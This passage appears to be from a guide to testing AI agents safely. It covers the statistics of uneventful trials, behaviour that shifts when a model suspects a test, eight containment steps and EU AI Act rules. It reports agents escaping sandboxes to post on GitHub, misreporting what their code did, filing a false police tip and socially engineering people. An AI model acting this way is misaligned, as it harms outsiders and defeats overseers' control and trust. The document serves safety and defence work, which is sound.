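These figures are illustrative, because real runs are not independent and a rate from one test doesn't apply to another. The UK figure combines seven models with very different records. Twenty runs would almost certainly include an incident at Claude Mythos 5's rate, and would have about a 44 per cent chance of including one at GPT-5.6 Sol's. The other five models had no incidents in a combined 44 runs. Even if all five behaved identically, the rule of three puts the upper limit on their incident rate at almost 7 per cent.

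Repeating one task provides less evidence than running the same number of different tasks. Suppose one task in ten contains a trap that always catches the agent. A tester who draws 30 tasks at random has about a 4 per cent chance of missing every trap. A tester who picks one task at random and repeats it 30 times has a 90 per cent chance of an uneventful trial, because the result depends only on which task was picked. Yue's weeks of practice were closer to the second kind of trial, since the agent worked on the same small inbox throughout.

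Incidents also cluster. Anthropic found that all four of its hacking incidents came from one outside firm's exercises. Testers who sampled only those exercises would have been more likely to find the problem than the overall rate implies, but they would probably have found nothing if their sample had left those exercises out. In the UK test, some agents left accounts and instructions that later agents used, so one bad run could make another more likely.

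An agent that runs around the clock has no obvious *n*. Its owner could count the same uneventful week as one run or as several hundred, and the upper bound would depend heavily on that choice.

The formula also holds only if the tester notices every incident. If the tester notices only a share *d* of them, the upper bound rises to about 3/(*nd*). After 30 apparently quiet runs, a tester who notices one incident in four can rule out only incident rates above roughly 40 per cent. The run that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police looked quiet for 72 days.

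An agent's own reports can hide an incident too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests of whether Claude Fable 5.2, a new Anthropic model, would cheat on tasks that made cheating easy. The model seemed so honest that peralice at first suspected the grading program was raising false alarms. A closer look showed that the model had given false figures for what its code did. A tester who relied on the model's explanations would have counted those runs as clean.

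### Size, data and pressure

Even a perfect count of runs without incident would measure the incident rate only under the trial's conditions. The real setting usually has more material (as Yue's inbox did), messier data and less patient people. Long jobs can also weaken instructions in ways other than compaction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at retaining instructions in long runs, and that training them specifically to retain them helped.

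The same post describes a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. Limited use inside the company exposed kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour getting around the sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it and used its method in a series of record-setting entries.

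Earlier models had given up on the GitHub submission when the sandbox blocked them. Someone who had tested only those models would have seen uneventful runs and might reasonably have credited the sandbox, although it already had the same weakness. A change of model can therefore make an old trial nearly worthless, even if the rest of the setup stays the same. Many agent owners switch models casually, to save money or to get a newer one.

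Practice data tends to be cleaner than real data. A practice inbox may contain nothing from strangers, but anyone who knows a real inbox's address can email it a prompt injection. Readers of Tom's Hardware raised this risk with Yue, whose agent could have exposed other services linked to it.

Social pressure is harder to reproduce in a private trial. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study gave in to people who kept complaining or insisted that something was urgent, and a tester alone on a practice account has little reason to do either. In Project Vend, Anthropic's own staff had grown bored with tricking the AI shopkeeper by the time reporters talked it into giving away its stock.

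A tester can make a trial more like the real job. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* proposes testing how a new model would handle past conversations with real users, with identifying details removed. It argues that ordinary tests cover too few situations, and often unrepresentative ones. A private tester could similarly run an agent on a copy of a full inbox. In Yue's case, this would probably have triggered compaction without putting the original at risk. But the copy would contain other people's messages, and the agent could still leak them if it had a way to send anything out.

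No trial covers every situation. OpenAI paused its long-running model, added safeguards and then restored limited access. On 20 July it reported no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since. That trial was also uneventful, though closely monitored. The next day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in came from a security test, so it didn't contradict the earlier report, but anyone who had read that report as a general assurance about OpenAI's agents would have been badly misled.

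### When the agent suspects a test

A trial can also differ from real use because the model suspects it is being tested. In one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in 96 per cent of runs Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure is from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), as relayed by a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). It comes from a single test, and the model may not have concluded in all of those runs that it was being evaluated. Still, a private trial with invented names and a dozen sample emails is probably easier to recognise than a government's test.

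peralice found that a model can behave better when it knows about a test, at least in one environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs there, but in only 7 per cent after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it took only a couple of days.

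Results from safety tests suggest that a trial could also make an agent look more dangerous than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models they studied did worse in the tests.

Hsu and Arnesen's explanation may reconcile the two findings. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance, but performance rose a lot when they told it the correct purpose of the evaluation and fell a lot when they told it a wrong one. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of skill may continue despite a warning in order to finish the task.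 peralice's line revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour, as well as that it was a test, so the drop in cheating fits this account fairly well.

In the UK test, Mythos 5 often wrongly reasoned that the real people it was targeting were part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that everything is simulated. This advice is also sensible for a private trial, where testers may be tempted to dismiss an odd action because the agent thought it was only practice.

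A tester needs a model that behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, a property Cheema calls "evaluation invariance". Without measuring this property, the tester can't tell whether the agent's suspicions made it look safer or more dangerous during an uneventful trial.

### What a quiet trial does establish

A quiet trial still shows that the tools work and that the agent can finish the job under those conditions. It is also evidence against common faults. If an agent has a one-in-three chance of making a particular mistake on each run, only about one in 190,000 trials of 30 independent runs would be free of it. Many faults in a new setup, such as a wrong password or a misunderstood request, are common ones, and a practice account is a good place to find them.

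The trial also shows the tester what normal behaviour looks like. If an agent usually reads 50 emails and drafts two replies in an evening, a sudden batch of 400 deletions will stand out. But the tester has to keep logs and read them while nothing is wrong, which is dull work that people tend to skip.

Some useful checks require the tester to intervene when nothing is going wrong. An owner who sends a stop message in the middle of a harmless task learns whether the agent stops and how long it takes. It would have been much better for Yue to discover the problem with stopping the agent by phone while it was sorting practice mail.

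OpenAI draws a more hopeful lesson from its own experience. Because it had limited access to the long-running model and monitored its use, it could pause the model when trouble appeared and turn the failures into new tests. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. This is a good argument for starting small, but only if someone is watching and can intervene. In an unsupervised trial no one is watching, and there may be no one able to intervene.

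If an agent has handled a practice inbox for thirty evenings without incident, that is a decent reason to let it run for another evening, but a much weaker reason to give it an inbox a hundred times larger and permission to delete messages.

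## How to set the limits of a test

A program outside the model that refused every delete command would have protected Summer Yue's inbox even after her agent forgot her instructions. Such a limit works even when nobody has foreseen the fault, so a tester should decide what an agent can access before writing its instructions. One limit is rarely enough, though. After its models broke into real systems, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. A private tester can build several layers in eight steps.

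### 1. List what the agent can reach, and check by trial

The list should cover everything the agent could read, change, spend or contact. People tend to forget the accounts a browser is already logged in to and the other devices on a home network.

A list records only what the tester believes, so the tester also has to check the limits by trying to cross them. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that their hacking exercises were offline. From the agent's machine and user account, the tester can try to open an outside website, email a second address of their own, and read a file outside the project folder. The same attempts from the tester's laptop would prove little, because different rules may apply there. Trying both kinds of internet address is worthwhile, since a firewall may block the older kind (IPv4) but not the newer kind (IPv6).

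Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with weakened hacking filters to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also wants them to have the model look for holes in the sandbox, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. A person supervises closely, the internet is off, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first.

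The escape attempt is too risky for most hobbyists, because the agent would be attacking a machine that may hold their own files. Asking the agent to read the settings and point out gaps takes little effort, but the tester still has to check the answer.

### 2. Block outbound access by default

The safest way to start is with a firewall that blocks every outgoing connection, then allow only the few addresses the job needs. If the tester blocked only dangerous sites, they would have to think of every one in advance, including every police tip line. For hacking tests, Anthropic recommends allowing a single outside connection, to the service that runs the model, and keeping the key for that service outside the test environment. A small relay program can hold the key and add it to each request, so the agent can use the model without being able to read the key.

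The agent must not be able to change the firewall. If it has administrator rights, it can rewrite the rules on its own machine, so those rules limit it only if it follows instructions to leave them alone. Many hosting companies offer a separate firewall in the customer's control panel, which the agent can't alter without access to the hosting account. According to its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI puts two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk tests, with controls to prevent anything inside a test from changing the test's boundaries. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still use, because any of them could become a way around the firewall.

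The tester should ask of each permitted address whether the agent could post anything there. If it could, downloading the necessary files beforehand is safer than opening the connection. UK AISI, which no longer grants internet access by default, now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit. It writes that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

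### 3. Use accounts, data and money made for the test

The agent should get a new email account, a hosting account with nothing else in it, and a copy of any data it will change. If it has to spend money, a prepaid card with $20 on it limits the loss to about $20. Cloud accounts need more care because a budget setting may only send a warning while spending continues. Each access key should allow only what the job requires and expire when the test ends.

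Invented data is better than a copy of real data for testing privacy. Because Danny was fictional, Shapira and colleagues could watch an agent give away his Social Security number without exposing a real person's.

These precautions mostly protect the tester. MJ Rathbun had its own accounts and virtual machine, and its operator's data stayed safe while the agent attacked Shambaugh. A new account can send strangers just as many unwanted messages as an old one, so separate accounts don't replace the outbound block.

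### 4. Replace email, forms and payments with simulated ones

A simulated mailbox can be a short program that saves each message in a folder and returns a delivery confirmation to the agent. Many payment companies offer a test mode that accepts invented card numbers. For a web form, the tester can run a copy of the page that stores the entries locally.

A more ambitious tester can have another language model simulate the outside world. In an experiment described in August 2026, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, to see what the habit would lead to. A second model invented the result of every tool call, so no real company's servers were at risk. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated third parties.

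Simulated tools are not enough if the agent can still reach the real ones. One of Anthropic's models reportedly used a real form because the practice form would not open. The tester should therefore keep the outbound block on even when the tools are simulated, and make sure that any practice form opens.

### 5. Require approval for actions that cannot be undone

Some tests would be useless with every tool simulated, so the agent may need to take a few real actions. A good rule is to require approval for any action the tester couldn't undo alone. The owner of a game server can restore yesterday's backup but can't unsend an email or make a volunteer forget an insult. Payments, official forms and deletions without a backup also need approval.

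The scaffold should hold each of these actions until a person approves it. Yue had told her agent to wait for permission, but no program enforced that instruction. The approver needs to see the actual recipient and text, or the actual command, because the agent's summary may be wrong. If nobody answers, the action shouldn't go ahead.

Requiring approval for every action can backfire, because someone who has approved 200 harmless file operations will probably approve the next one without reading it. The tester can reduce the number of requests by making more actions reversible. For instance, a nightly backup that the agent can't alter removes the need to approve most deletions.

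### 6. Write a truthful scope and give the agent a way to stop

Anthropic now wants every prompt for a hacking test to state the targets, the permitted actions and the boundaries of the network. It recommends instructions such as "You should not access the internet" over claims such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left a connection open, the claim is false, and a model that gets online may conclude that the internet is fake. The instruction applies even if a connection is open.

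Instructions also help when a test uses simulated tools and the tester may not want to reveal that a mailbox is fake. The tester can tell the agent to "treat every person, account and website as real" without saying anything false, and this is still good advice if the agent somehow reaches a real mailbox.

The scope of a test has to cover how agents may act as well as what they may target. The UK institute had not told its agents to avoid social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. Its technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), calls this a recognised part of hacking. An agent given a hacking task could therefore treat it as allowed. The institute thought clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour.

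The prompt should also tell the agent that it may stop, and that reporting what blocked it is an acceptable result. The tester should check beforehand that the stop command works, since an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 used a broken one eight times in an exercise. Anthropic wants testers to confirm that a task is solvable, because agents often look for other ways to complete an unsolvable one. A hobbyist can check by doing the task once by hand.

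During a long run, the scope belongs in the standing instructions that the scaffold sends with every request. If it appears only in the chat, it may be lost when the chat is summarized, as Yue's order was.

### 7. Have someone watching who can halt the run

An unsupervised run, in which nobody approves each action, can still have someone ready to stop it. Anthropic wants testers to use an automatic monitor that is given the scope and tracks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the run goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

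Under OpenAI's plan, the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on ending a test automatically when nobody answers. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is a good sign, but it is easier to design monitoring that catches a past incident than monitoring that catches a new one.

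A hobbyist can't be on call all night but can use the same principle of pausing when in doubt. The scaffold could end each run after two hours, $5 of spending or ten blocked connections, whichever comes first. The owner could also run the agent only when someone is awake and near a computer.

To stop the agent, the owner should shut down the whole machine from the hosting company's control panel and then cancel the agent's keys. A chat message may reach the agent too late, and a background program can keep running after the conversation that started it has ended.

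### 8. Decide in advance who will be told

Before the run, the tester should write down who will contact any outsider the test affects, how quickly, and which logs to keep. These decisions are harder afterwards, when the tester is embarrassed and still doesn't know everything that happened. OpenAI is now deciding in advance who may pause a test, isolate systems and coordinate messages to affected parties.

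A tester who finishes investigating before warning an outsider may leave that person to act on false information. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic wrote that it told the Philadelphia police about the false tip as soon as its technical review was complete. If a detective had been following up the tip, a two-line warning on the day the company found it would have been much more useful.

The warning should describe what the agent did and when, identify the account it used, and name a person who will answer questions. The model that sent the tip included a request for the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty, so an officer who doubted the message would have had nobody to call.

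### The friends' game server with limits

On the invented server for ten friends, the whitelist kept strangers out of the game but did not restrict the agent. The owner could apply the eight steps as follows.

| What the agent could reach | New limit | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Any website or inbox | An external firewall permits only the game's login and update servers and the relay to the model | The agent finds a flaw in one of the permitted services |
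| The host machine | A separate rented machine, with nightly backups stored elsewhere | The friends lose up to a day of building |
| Stored passwords | The owner keeps the hosting key, and the relay holds the model's key | A friend types a password into the chat |
| Downloaded add-ons | The agent asks for an add-on and the owner downloads it | The owner misses malicious code |
| Players' chat | The agent sees only messages addressed to it, and everyone has agreed to this | The model's provider also receives those messages |
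| The hosting bill | The agent can't rent machines, and the model account has a spending cap | The owner pays for one machine and the capped fees |

The written scope can be short:

> You look after one game server. You may restart it, change its settings and ask the owner for add-ons. Do not contact anyone except the owner and the ten players. Treat everyone as a real person. If you can't fix something within these limits, stop and describe the problem, which is an acceptable result.

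Suppose an add-on makes the server crash again. The agent can't send its forty bug reports to the volunteer who maintains the add-on, but it can draft one for the owner. The owner reads the draft, checks that the fault is real and sends the report, so the volunteer spends a few minutes on it instead of a weekend.

Most of the remaining risk falls on the friends. One of them could still talk the agent into using its administrator rights against another, so a program outside the model should check the player's account before running a powerful command. The agent may also report that it has fixed something that is still broken. A stranger could be harmed if malicious code in an add-on got past both the owner and the firewall, or if the owner started forwarding the agent's drafts without reading them.

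### What the limits cost

The limits make the test less realistic. An agent that can't search the web may fail to fix a fault that a connected agent would fix easily, so the owner may underestimate the agent. Messages to a simulated mailbox get no reply unless someone writes one. The owner also won't find out how volunteers react to machine-written bug reports, but testing that would involve volunteers who never agreed to take part.

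Someone who already knows how to rent and run a server could probably set up the basic limits in an afternoon, then spend a few minutes a day on approvals. The safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic are far more expensive because they include independent network layers, staff on call and models that monitor other models. A hobbyist can't reasonably be expected to match these, but can get some of the same protection by running the test for less time and giving the agent fewer tools.

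Even the easier steps can be not worth taking when the agent can't reach any outsider and the tester can restore whatever it breaks. For example, if an agent only plays a game on a computer with no connection except to its model, a backup and a spending cap are enough. Approving its moves or planning how to notify outsiders would waste time.

A test that sends live messages to strangers is different, because they bear the consequences if the tester skips the safeguards. If the tester has no time to read those messages before they go out, a smaller test is more sensible. If guarding the agent takes longer than the job itself, doing the job by hand is better unless the aim is to study the agent.

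### Widening by stages

A tester who has set tight limits will eventually want to relax some of them, and can do so gradually. In an invented example, a clinic lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a doctor reviews the decisions after the fact. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample. In the first stage, a doctor can catch a bad prescription before the patient gets it. In the second, the patient may already be using the treatment when the doctor sees the mistake, which is easier to accept for an acne cream than for a drug with dangerous side effects.

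The number of cases also limits how much evidence each stage can provide. If the doctors found no serious error in the first 100 cases, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 3 per cent by the rule of three. After 500 cases without one, it would be about 0.6 per cent. These bounds again assume that the cases are independent and that the reviewers catch every error.

Weekly samples are better at catching a persistent problem than a single bad decision, and small samples may take months to reveal a rare fault. Suppose a doctor checks 20 prescriptions a week and one in 100 is wrong. The doctor would find no error in about 82 per cent of weeks, but would have about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one over ten weeks.

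A private tester should change one thing at a time, as the clinic does when it loosens supervision in stages while keeping the list of treatments short. If the owner of the game server stops approving changes and opens the firewall on the same day, the owner will struggle to tell which decision caused the next problem.

The owner might, for example, approve each of the agent's first 30 changes to the server, read the next 100 at the end of the day they are made, and then check a few every week. The owner should choose these numbers before the test starts, or they may be tempted to move on when the approvals become boring. They should also decide what will return the agent to the previous stage, such as any attempt to contact an outsider. A new model or tool should return it to the first stage.

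Review after the fact is suitable only for actions that someone can reverse, such as a change to the game's settings. The agent should still need approval before it messages a stranger, even after 500 good messages, unless the stranger has agreed to receive messages from it.

### Duties to outsiders

Testers can practically get consent when they know who will be involved. Before the agent starts, the game server's owner can tell the nine friends what it will read and which company will process their messages, then ask whether they agree. Anyone who declines needs an alternative, such as a chat channel that the agent can't see.

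A tester can't ask permission from people the agent will choose to contact later, so the tester has to either prevent that contact or review each message and send only those a considerate person would send. A label identifying the sender as an AI agent is useful if it also gives the address of a human who will reply, but it doesn't amount to consent.

The tester also has a duty to look for harm, because the people affected may not know about it. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had detected the break-ins before being told. A tester who finds harm should inform those affected and help to repair it. The UK institute did this when it worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left on the site.

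The Philadelphia police said that technology companies must take "all appropriate steps necessary" to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement (quoted in Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). That seems a reasonable demand of anyone, company or hobbyist, who gives an agent access to random public forms.

A test can also be subject to the rules of the outside services it uses. GitHub confirmed to the UK institute that some actions by the institute's agents had broken GitHub's terms of service. Testers should read a service's rules on automated accounts before the run.

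### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules for testing AI systems on the public, but they cover only some systems. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into use, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

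The EU AI Act's *Article 60* lets a provider, meaning an organisation or person that develops a system or has one developed, test a high-risk system in this way before release. High-risk systems include those listed in Annex III of the Act, for uses such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing. The main conditions are:

- Plan. The provider writes down the test's aims, methods, location, duration, participants and monitoring, and submits this to the national authority that supervises the market.
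- Approval. The authority must approve the test and the plan. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, this counts as approval, except in countries whose law doesn't allow tacit approval.
- Registration and time limit. The provider generally has to register the test in an EU database. The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six after notifying the authority and explaining why.
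- Consent. Participants must freely agree beforehand, after receiving clear information about the test's nature and aims and any inconvenience it may cause, under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, the law firm's copy of the text. There is an exception for law enforcement when asking for consent would make the test impossible, but the test must then not harm the participants.
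- Reversibility. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

Participants may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The provider must report serious incidents to the authority and is liable under existing law for damage the test causes.

These conditions are much like the eight steps, but the reversibility rule is stricter than asking for approval, because even an approved email to a stranger can't be reversed once the stranger has read it.

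The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU AI Act in July 2026. Article 60 had covered only the uses in Annex III, and now also covers products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act's new *Article 60a* lets each member state allow similar tests for products in Section B of Annex I, which includes vehicles and aircraft, if it first adopts its own framework.

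The amendment also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, by 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for Annex I products, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Article 60 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so the delay doesn't appear to suspend the rules on testing.

### What the law leaves to the tester

Most of the tests described here would probably fall outside Article 60 even if they had all taken place in the EU. An agent that sends thank-you notes, fixes open-source code or fills in example forms does not clearly fit any use listed in Annex III. The hacking exercises measured what models could do, and nobody intended them to involve the public.

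Andon Labs' café in Stockholm comes closest. Its agent hired the baristas, and Annex III covers AI systems for recruitment. But it hired them in spring 2026, before Article 60 applied. Even under today's rules, lawyers could dispute whether the café is a temporary test or a system already in use.

The Act's definition of real-world testing leaves another gap, because it covers tests that check whether a system meets the Act's requirements. Someone who runs an agent unsupervised on the internet out of curiosity isn't checking that, so the test may not count, however many real people it affects. The Act also excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer, the person or organisation that uses an AI system, so the owner of the friends' game server would probably have no duties under the Act.

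The consent rule also protects only the subjects of a test, whom the Act defines as people who participate in it. That definition fits a job applicant whose CV the system assesses, but it is much less clear whether it includes a programmer who receives an unexpected email or a maintainer whom an agent tries to deceive. Other laws that the AI Act leaves in force, including data protection law, would still protect them. But for most small private tests, no authority will read the plan beforehand, so the tester has to decide whether the test could affect outsiders and what to do about it.
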